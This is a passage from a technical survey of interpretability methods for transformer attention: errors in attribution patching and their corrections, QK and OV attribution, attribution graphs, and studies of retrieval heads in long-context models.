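That assumption fails badly for the queries and keys of a sharp lookup. Suppose a head chooses between two writes and the latest one leads by 10 points, which gives it a weight of 0.99995. In the other run, a different key puts it 10 points behind, so swapping in that key lowers the weight by 0.9999. Attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.0009, about 1,100 times too small, because it multiplies the 20-point change by the slope of softmax at a lead of 10, where one point changes the weight by 0.000045. If a lead of 3 became a deficit of 3, the estimate would be too small by a factor of only about 3. Attribution patching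 is therefore more likely to miss what controls a lookup when the lookup is more reliable.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, the method found many important queries and keys that attribution patching had overlooked.

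Gradient-based estimates of a head's effect can be badly wrong when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true effect. One remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

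### When exact patches miss the same thing

Some important attention scores have gradients near zero for a different reason. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of an output z with respect to the score a_j of position j:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Here s_k is the attention weight on position k, and g_k is how much z changes as that weight changes. If all the positions with substantial weight contribute the same information, the differences g_j − g_k are zero, and so is the gradient. In one of the paper's examples, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two positions before softmax moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed.

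The dense flip-flop solution, which spreads attention over every write that stored the current bit, would behave this way. Exactly patching a single score would have no effect either, so approximating single patches more accurately can't solve the problem. Edin and colleagues instead flatten the softmax during the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several scores together. They found such redundancy in every input they tested, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset.

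### A second-order correction

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error in attribution patching's estimates of head and MLP neuron effects to the response of later layers, not to the patched component's own nonlinearity. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. For attention heads, they patched outputs, not queries or keys, so their finding doesn't conflict with the softmax problem that Kramár and colleagues describe.

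Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ = a′ − a, ∇M is the gradient ∂M/∂a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. One extra backward pass gives Hδ without computing the whole matrix. For large changes, the method divides the patch into several steps and applies the formula to each.

The main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows four of the 14 combinations of model and task.

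| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual completion, the error stayed above 30% in all five models even after five steps. Results look better across all heads, with the correction typically cutting an attention head's relative error by 72% to 90% in four models. However, the heads with the largest effects matter most for identifying a mechanism.

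Such an error can make a circuit analysis miss an important head. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names in the IOI task, has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

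Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction relative to the original estimate as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

The correction wouldn't fix the estimate for the sharp lookup above if we patched its key. At a lead of 10, the second derivative of softmax is also almost zero, so one correction raises the predicted drop only from 0.0009 to about 0.01, while the true drop is 0.9999. Five steps would give about 0.86. Recalculating the softmax, as Kramár and colleagues do, takes less compute and is exact for that step.

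Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors on a single prompt often have the same sign, so the median error of a small sample can serve as the correction. On MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. Correcting each head's average effect with errors from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B.

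## Tracing by attribution: explaining where a head looks and what it copies

Attribution divides one result of a model's run, such as a logit or an attention score, into contributions from different parts of the model. Unlike patching, which shows the effect of changing a value inside the model, it leaves the run unchanged. It can show why a head attended to a position and how much the vector it copied from there mattered, neither of which an attention map shows.

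### How much the copied vector matters

Position j adds the vector a_ij f(x_j) to a head's output, where a_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j is the copied vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of this product, ‖a_ij f(x_j)‖, instead of the weight alone. Length still doesn't show which answer the vector favours. Direct logit attribution does, by comparing the vector with the directions that the model uses to score the right token and a wrong one:

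direct effect = a_ij f(x_j) · (u_right − u_wrong)

Here u_t is the vector that converts the final residual stream into the logit of token t, with the scale of the last normalization held fixed. In the following example, a copied vector adds its first coordinate to the right token's logit and its second to the wrong token's.

| Position | Weight | Copied vector | Length after weighting | Direct effect |
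|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (3, 0) | 0.6 | +0.60 |

The head attends most to position 1, but it favours the right answer because of position 2. Attention maps can be misleading in the same way for flip-flop models that attend mostly to a wrong token.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern throughout BERT, an early Transformer that reads a whole text at once. Its heads put very large weights on the separator token between passages, yet earlier work had found that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. This is because the more weight a head put on a separator, the shorter the vector it copied from there tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separators contributed little. A head that has nothing useful to copy can apparently direct its attention to them instead.

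Direct logit attribution also has a weakness, because it assumes that whatever a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager et al., 2023) describes a four-layer model in which six heads in the third layer remove about 91% of what one first-layer head has written. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method credited the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its credit stayed the same, as it did on three other prompts, so the head could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard. This is one head in one small model, but their suggestion to test prompts with different right answers and check the result with patching applies generally.

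The method also does not measure indirect effects. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head matters because it changes the keys of a later head. Its direct effect on the answer could be zero even though copying fails without it.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Researchers can explain where a head attends by splitting up its attention score. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the residual streams at the query and key positions. If each stream is a sum of parts, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a query-stream part with a key-stream part.

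The parts are usually features, which are directions in the residual stream that stand for some property of the text, such as "this token is a first name". Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. With features, the stream at position i becomes

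x_i = Σ_m c_m(i) d_m + b + e_i

where d_m is the direction of feature m, c_m(i) is how active it is at position i, b is a fixed bias and e_i is the error, the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Leaving out the factor √d, the score is

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n c_m(i) c_n(j) · d_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_n + terms that contain a bias or an error

This sum is called a QK attribution. In the induction example `7 K 2 M 7`, suppose that "token is 7" has an activation of 2 at the last position, "previous token is 7" has an activation of 1.5 at `K`, and the weights between them give a coefficient of 2. The pair then adds 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 to the score of `K`. The table includes two more invented pairs.

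| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | At `K` | At `M` |
|---|---|---|---|
| token is 7 | previous token is 7 | 6 | 0 |
| token is a digit | previous token is a digit | 3 | 3 |
| token is a digit | token is a letter | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 4 |

`K` gets about 400 (e⁶) times as much attention as `M`, entirely because of the first pair. The other two pairs make up 40% of the score at `K`, but they don't affect the choice between `K` and `M` because they add the same amount at `M`. Someone who looked only at the attribution for `K` would not notice this.

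### Adding attention to attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how a model reached one particular output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs by replacing a model's MLPs with features from a trained substitute network. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the substitute's errors. Each edge gives the effect of one node on another. To keep these effects linear, the researchers froze the attention weights at their values in the original run, so the graphs show what moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions.

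That omits the most important step in copying. Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model copied the name from earlier in the text. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs essentially useless in cases like this.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. For each edge, they first calculate how much each head contributes:

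a_ij · c_s c_t · (d_tᵀ W_O W_V d_s)

Here s is the source feature at the attended position j, and t is the target feature at position i. QK attributions then explain why the most important heads attended to position j. The method uses features from every layer so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads. Otherwise, the number of possible routes through successive heads would grow exponentially with the distance between the two features. However, this means that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

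On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found both steps of the induction circuit, but in a looser form than the textbook one. In the first step, heads moved "Aunt" to the "Sally" position mainly because a first name matched a title before it. (*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports a similar result in GPT-2 small, tracing part of a previous-token head's attention to a match between "names" and "follows a name".) In the second step, heads at the last "Aunt" attended more to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

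A match on "name of an aunt or uncle" couldn't distinguish Sally from a second aunt in the same text. More specific matches can work alongside it. After "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", for example, the query feature "Mary" matched "token after Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features also matched each other.

Which head attends to a token can also carry information. The model had similar features at "banana" whether it was asked if a banana is yellow or if a banana is red, but different heads attended to that token. One set attended when the colour was right and led to "Yes", and another attended when it was wrong and led to "No". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

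Kamath and colleagues state several limits of their method. It explains attention scores, but attention weights also depend on the scores of all the other positions, as in the table above. They have those scores but no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. They also left out the effect of position, which could determine which of two aunts a head attends to. Error terms sometimes hide where a feature came from. In a multiple-choice question, for example, they found that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but not how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

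Other decompositions recover some of what is missing. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and key into an average and a deviation from that average. The product of the average query and the average key shows how a head's attention varies with position. The product of the average query and a specific key shows which tokens the head favours regardless of the query.

### Heads on ordinary text

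A head that copies names on one prompt may do something else on most text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for checking this. The tool shows a head's attention across a large sample of text and calculates QK attributions for any pair of tokens. It also calculates OV attributions, which split the copied vector into pairs of features, one at the attended token and one in the output. Lin and Chanin have since made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

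One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 performs fuzzy induction on poems. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". The QK attribution pairs a vowel sound at the end of the current line with a line break after a similar sound, so the head matches by rhyme. The OV attribution is that of an ordinary induction head, where attending to a line break makes the output favour a line break, so all of the fuzziness is in the QK circuit.

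Another head has three unrelated behaviours. Researchers already knew that it helps the model measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the first. The internal vectors for the three behaviours form separate clusters.

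A third head helps answer multiple-choice questions, but these are a small part of what it does. Its OV circuit always copies the attended content. Its QK circuit seems to match content the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to use it. The features involved differ completely between, say, multiple-choice questions and dialogues, although the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single behaviour, but they can't describe it precisely enough to test the description on new text.

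Even a clear pattern may cover only part of what a head does. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly, a fourth head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "a real laugh". The word itself was unrelated to the reason, and the attention map doesn't show that an earlier head had copied Zambian features to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

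### The years after 1986

An explanation can fit every example and still be wrong about some inputs, as happened with the head that reads years. Claude's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes `1` and `776`, and the head attends from the second to the first. The QK attributions pair a feature for the token `1` with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head does this for all 1,000 years. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention maps and attributions had not shown this boundary, and the researchers don't explain it.

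An attribution can't reveal such a boundary by itself because it divides up a score the head produced on one input. For 1776, it shows that `1` and `776` interact. A researcher who generalizes from `776` to "any three digits" goes beyond that evidence.

Checking more examples can still miss the exceptions, which are the 13 years from 1987 to 1999, or 1.3% of the total. A researcher who tested 50 of the 1,000 years at random would have about a 52% chance of missing all 13. Looking at the examples where the head attends most strongly would be even less likely to reveal them, because the head attends weakly in those years.

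The full test was possible because there are only 1,000 such years, whereas nobody can list every contract from which a model might have to copy a clause. Weak attention in one head also doesn't mean that the model makes a mistake, since other heads may process 1987 correctly. Luger and colleagues didn't report any wrong answers about those years.

They also note that they examined one pair of tokens at a time. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score, and examining any single pair would not reveal this. The flip-flop lookup depends on the same kind of competition between tokens.

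### One behaviour in several heads

A single head may also be too small a unit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple components, most of which span several heads. With components instead of features, the score between two tokens at distance τ is

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n (x_i · v_m) (u_mᵀ R_τ u_n) (v_n · x_j)

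Component m reads the query position along v_m, and component n reads the key position along v_n. R_τ is RoPE's rotation for the distance between the two positions, so this formula includes the effect of position, which Kamath and colleagues left out.

One pair of components accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens in several second-layer heads. Removing the pair's query component greatly reduced that attention in every head where it had been strong, while removing any other query component made no visible difference. The heads mostly copied different information from the recent tokens, so they weren't duplicates. Someone studying only the layer's best-known previous-token head would have missed the rest of this shared mechanism. Even that head puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

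### Finding the signals that direct attention

Three methods from 2026 look for the information that directs a head without first training a dictionary of features. They differ in how much the researcher has to know in advance.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher names. Suppose a prompt places nine objects in boxes and asks which box holds the jam. To test whether a head uses the object's identity, they average the product of query and key over many prompts, once for the box that holds the queried object and once for the same box when the question is about a different object:

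ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ]

Whatever is the same in both cases cancels out. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its strongest independent directions, then shows which directions in the queries and keys carry the property. In Llama 3.1 8B, identity took up nine or ten dimensions of a head, and the object's place in the list took up two or three. Swapping the identity and place parts of the keys between two boxes moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping random directions had almost no effect.

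The method can also split each box's score into a part from identity, a part from order and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part gave some support to one wrong box and the identity part to another, although neither was obvious from the final attention weights. Such near misses could help researchers study a model that rarely gives a wrong answer. But the method finds only properties that someone has thought to look for. In tests on small models with known properties, it also failed to separate those properties when a head had too few dimensions to keep them apart.

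*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces UNPACK, which needs only a target token. It starts with each component's direct effect on that token's logit and passes the credit back through queries, keys, values and MLPs to the input. On 100 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the best version gave the correct name the most credit 97% of the time. Versions that traced only the keys did so at most 21% of the time.

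That 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because attribution will naturally credit the place where a copied name appears. Chen and colleagues also traced the logit of the wrong name, which occurs twice in each prompt. Its first mention got 22% of the positive credit and its second only 7%, compared with 24% for a name in the same position that wasn't a repeat. This matches earlier patching results, which showed that the model uses the second mention to detect the repetition and suppress the name. The researchers tested the method only on this task, whose circuit they already knew, and to recover the known connections between heads, they had to specify whether to look at queries, keys or values.

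ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), starts from a single instance of a head attending to a position. It splits the head's QK matrix into its singular directions and treats each earlier component's output along each direction as a possible signal. It then removes the most influential signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold, recalculating the softmax over all positions each time to account for competition between them. Repeating this for the heads that produced the signals gives a circuit for a single prompt, using one run of the model and no paired prompt.

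On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, the circuits averaged 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for the previous version of the method. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a test then checked whether the description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. By this fairly low standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, and its threshold is a rule of thumb.

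The circuits show that one head can reach the right answer in different ways. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", a name-copying head in GPT-2 small found "Kelly" through a signal that marked the second item of a pair. When the right name came first, the same head relied on more general signals about parallel structure. Averaging over both word orders would blur this difference, and a fault in one signal might affect only one order. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they don't show whether such faults occur.

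## Heads that fetch an answer from a long text

Patching and attribution are usually used to find the heads that mattered for a particular prompt. Another approach is to search the whole model for heads that regularly copy an answer out of a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named these retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. Later studies confirm that models depend on such heads but disagree about which heads qualify.

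### The needle test and the retrieval score

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask a question that only the needle answers. For one needle, Wu and colleagues used a recommendation that visitors to San Francisco eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

A head copies a token if, while the model is writing that token, the head's highest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

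retrieval score = needle tokens copied by the head / all needle tokens

Suppose the needle is the code `7 K 2 M`, at positions 501 to 504, and the model writes it correctly.

| Token being written | Position with the highest weight | Token there | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `7` | 501 | `7` | Yes |
| `K` | 502 | `K` | Yes |
| `2` | 502 | `K` | No, wrong token |
| `M` | 88 | `M` | No, outside the needle |

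This head scores 2/4 = 0.5. The size of the highest weight makes no difference, so a head that puts 10% of its attention on the right token scores as well as one that puts 90% there, as long as no other position gets more.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 insertion points. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. The conference version of the paper, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports that only 0.1% to 0.8% of heads scored above 0.5.

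The same heads mostly kept this role when developers trained a model further on long texts or fine-tuned it for chat. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* found high overlap between the retrieval heads that models learn from synthetic data and those they learn from real data.

### What happens without them

When Wu and colleagues masked (zeroed) the 20 highest-scoring heads in a version of Llama 2 7B, its accuracy on the needle test was 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they masked 20 random heads. With the highest-scoring heads masked, the model still wrote fluently, but it might recommend the beach instead of the sandwich. With fewer of those heads masked, it often retrieved only part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park.

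Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on other tasks. When Mistral 7B solved maths problems step by step, masking 100 retrieval heads cut its accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%. Masking 100 random heads cut it to 21.3%, so part of the loss came from masking that many heads of any kind. When the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, masking made little difference, but the model got under 3% of these problems right even with no heads masked.

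Wu and colleagues also looked at failures in models with no heads masked. When a model copied the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were attending to that passage. When it made something up, they were mostly attending to the first token of the input, which often receives attention that serves no other purpose. Wu and colleagues conclude that the activation of these heads explains whether an answer is faithful to the text.

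Part of that link follows from the definition. A head can score only when the model outputs a token from the needle. If the model outputs "Golden Gate Bridge" instead, every head scores zero on those words, wherever it attends. The attention to the first token is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's output. But the heads may have attended there because an earlier layer failed to give them a usable query.

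### Detecting heads from the question

The retrieval score counts only exact copying. It misses a head that locates a passage the model then paraphrases, and a head that does its work while the model is still reading the question. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, changed the definition to include such heads. Their method, QRHead, measures how much attention the question pays to the passages that contain the evidence:

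QRscore = (1/|q|) Σ_t Σ_j a_tj

Here t runs over the |q| tokens of the question, j runs over the tokens of the relevant passages, and a_tj is the head's attention weight from t to j. If a question has two tokens, and the head puts 30% of the first token's attention and 10% of the second's on the relevant passage, the score is 0.2. Computing the score requires knowing which passage is relevant, but not the answer, and the model doesn't have to generate any text.

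The researchers computed this score on 70 realistic questions about long chat histories. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the 32 highest-scoring heads were also among the top 32 by the copying score. That is still far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 32 from the model's 1,024 heads would share one head on average.

Masking the 32 QRHeads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the top 32 heads by copying score did much less damage. This is surprising because the copying score selects heads on the needle test itself. A head that visibly copies the answer may therefore be easier to do without than one that helps find it.

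The attention of these heads also works well for finding relevant passages. Zhang and colleagues used it to select passages from the text, and Llama 3.1 8B did over 10% better on two benchmarks when given only those passages than when given the full text. The model therefore made some of its errors on the full text even though its own heads could identify the relevant passages.

### Do the heads change from token to token?

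Both scores average over many examples, which could hide changes in which heads do the copying. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test at every step, giving each head a 1 if it copied the current token and a 0 otherwise. The needles contained random identifiers, which the models could not have memorized.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at an average step, and 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once. Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at consecutive steps using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.28, which would mean about six shared heads if each step used 13.

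The similarity between the active heads and the 20 best heads averaged 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when the researchers extended the list to 100 heads. The measure falls automatically as the list gets longer. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, it can't exceed 0.13 even if every active head is on the list. The measured value is close to that maximum, so nearly all the active heads at a typical step come from the top 100, about a tenth of the model's heads. The researchers instead took the drop as evidence that the active heads don't simply rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool.

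The masking experiment shows more directly that the changes matter. At each step, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to see which heads were copying, masked those heads and made the model write the token again. Accuracy fell much further than when they masked the same number, on average, of top-ranked or random heads. When they masked 20 active heads per step, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, although several of the usual top 20 heads took over as copying heads. The comparison favours the active heads, however, because the researchers chose them after seeing which token the model was about to write.

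Choosing heads step by step had less practical value. In a test on questions that require several facts, five heads selected the text that the model could read. Llama 3.1 8B answered 45.6% of questions exactly right with heads predicted separately for each retrieval, compared with 39.8% with a fixed set. Three other models gained less than two points, and Llama 3.2 3B did better with the fixed set. With ten heads instead of five, the advantage for Llama 3.1 8B shrank to 0.6 points.

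### Slow rotations and long distances

RoPE rotates each pair of dimensions in a query or key at a different speed. In a head with d dimensions, pair i turns by θ^(−2i/d) radians per token, where the constant θ is the RoPE base. The first pair (i = 0) completes a full turn about every six tokens, while the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million when θ = 500,000 and d = 128. Developers often raise θ to extend a model's context, which slows every pair except the first.

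*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tested whether a higher RoPE base prevents retrieval heads from forming. It counted the heads that, in more than 10% of tests, put their highest attention weight on the needle just before the model answered.

| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
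| OLMo-2 7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

Models with a higher RoPE base don't have fewer retrieval heads. But the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base. Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2, for example, have the same base but very different numbers of retrieval heads.

In a second experiment, Bayram set the slowest-rotating dimensions to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2 and tested the model on texts of 4,096 tokens. Zeroing 16 of the 128 dimensions reduced accuracy from 100% to 88.5%, and zeroing 32 reduced it to 17.5%. Accuracy stayed at 98% when 32 random dimensions were zeroed instead. Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads in the same layers had no effect.

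A likely reason is that slow dimensions let a head match content at any distance. Over 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair of dimensions in OLMo-2 turns by about half a degree, so a key that matches the query nearby also matches it far away. A fast pair turns hundreds of times over that distance, so its contribution to the score depends on exactly where the needle is.

The effect went in the same direction in all five models Bayram tested this way, but its size depended on how the study identified the heads. One alternative detector measured attention to the needle while the model wrote the answer. In Qwen2.5, the sets of heads found by the two detectors had a similarity of only 0.22. In Mistral 7B, zeroing slow dimensions in half of the heads found by the original detector reduced accuracy modestly, and doing the same to other heads also reduced it. With the alternative detector, accuracy fell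 to zero, and zeroing those dimensions in other heads no longer hurt it. A weak masking result can therefore mean that the researcher masked the wrong heads.

### Are they induction heads?

In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a search tool from retrieval heads and then examined what those heads match. HeadMem reads a long text once, before any question is asked, and stores only the keys of 16 selected heads. When a question arrives, the model reads the question without the text, compares its queries with the stored keys and rereads the 2,048 best-matching tokens. The comparison omits RoPE's rotation of queries and keys, so the heads must find the answer without using its position.

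With Llama 3.1 8B and texts of 128,000 tokens, the selected passages contained the answer to 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard method that searches for shared words.

The researchers also masked these heads while the model read the full text normally. Each text had 32,000 tokens and eight questions.

| Heads masked in Llama 3.1 8B | Detected heads | Random heads (median) |
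|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 16 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 48.2 |

Masking 16 heads gives the clearest evidence, because removing 16 random heads from the same layers did little harm. Removing 64 random heads lowered the score by 34 points, so the drop to 7.1 partly reflects general damage. In Bayram's study, OLMo-2 still answered every question after losing 87 random heads, but it only had to find one passphrase in a text of at most 4,096 tokens, and such an easy test can miss damage that a harder one would reveal.

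On random sequences shown twice, the detected heads in Llama had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the rest. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the induction score and the detection score was 0.70 in Llama and 0.45 in Mistral. When a word in the question also occurred in the text, Llama's detected heads put 9% of that word's attention on the token right after the match, as an induction head would. Qwen2.5's detected heads attended to the matching word itself, so they don't fit the usual definition of an induction head. Ma and colleagues call the whole group token-matching heads.

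Some overlap with induction heads is built into the original retrieval score. Once the model has written the `7` of `7 K 2 M`, an induction head attends to the `K` just as the model is about to write it. If none of these tokens occurs elsewhere, the head can score 3/4 without using the question. Only the first token of the answer tests whether a head can find the needle. HeadMem's detection avoids this problem by using attention from the question, before the model writes any of the answer. But its test questions often share words with the evidence, as BM25's good results suggest, and this also favours heads that match tokens.

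Matching words in the question isn't enough when the evidence forms a chain. Suppose a text states in different places that A is 52, B equals A and C equals B, and the question asks which variables equal 52. Matching "52" finds the statement about A but misses the other two, which don't contain the number. The tested chains had five statements, and HeadMem's selection never included all five. Adding the missing statements by hand raised Llama's score on 128,000-token texts from 35.8 to 98.8. The model could combine the statements once it had them, so the failure was in finding them.

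However, the heads can find some evidence that shares no words with the question. On a benchmark where the question and needle are related only by meaning, as "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower" are, HeadMem scored 34.8 with texts of 8,000 tokens, while BM25 scored 9.0. HeadMem's score fell to 5.5 at 128,000 tokens. At least some of the detected heads must match more than identical tokens, which fits the looser forms of induction that researchers have found in other models. Many retrieval heads in Llama can therefore be called induction heads, but the two terms aren't interchangeable.

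### Strengthening attention while the model writes

If retrieval heads find the right passage but the model still answers wrongly, their signal may be too weak. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a task in which the model follows a path through a long list of connections. Each point on the path has only one connection leading onward, so every step is a lookup.

As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, its QRHeads still ranked the right connection in the top 5%, but the share of attention it received fell sharply. Ye and colleagues conclude that the heads still identify the relevant text, but that dilution weakens their signal.

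But a place in the top 5% is a loose standard for an exact lookup. In a list of 1,000 connections, the right one could rank as low as 50th. The heads could then attend to roughly the right places but still rank a wrong connection above the right one.

DySCO tries to strengthen the signal without training. Before the model writes each token, the method does three things:

1. It runs the model up to the middle layers and averages the attention of the QRHeads, giving some weight to earlier steps.
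2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold at least 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds log β to the scores of the selected tokens in every head of the model, where β is greater than 1, and runs the model again to choose the next token.

Adding log β to a score multiplies its exponential by β. Suppose a head puts 5% of its attention on the right connection, 15% on wrong ones that DySCO also selected, and 80% on other text. With β = 3, the shares become 11%, 32% and 57%. Attention to the right connection roughly doubles, but the selected wrong ones still get three times as much. Within a head, the method can shift attention away from tokens it leaves out, but it doesn't change the relative shares of the tokens it selects.

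With lists of 16,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on whole paths from 19% to 33%. Sharpening all attention equally gave 25%. Using random heads to select the tokens gave 20%, so the choice of heads mattered. At 32,000 tokens, DySCO raised accuracy only from 1% to 2%. Ye and colleagues also report gains on more realistic tasks, including 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of reasoning over long documents.

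These gains are evidence that dilution causes some of the errors, but most of the errors on long paths remained. Because DySCO changes attention in every head, an improvement doesn't show which head had failed.

### Training the retrieval heads

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used masking to create training data. Their method, RetMask, gives the same instructions to a model and to a copy with its retrieval heads masked, then trains the model to prefer its own responses to the copy's.

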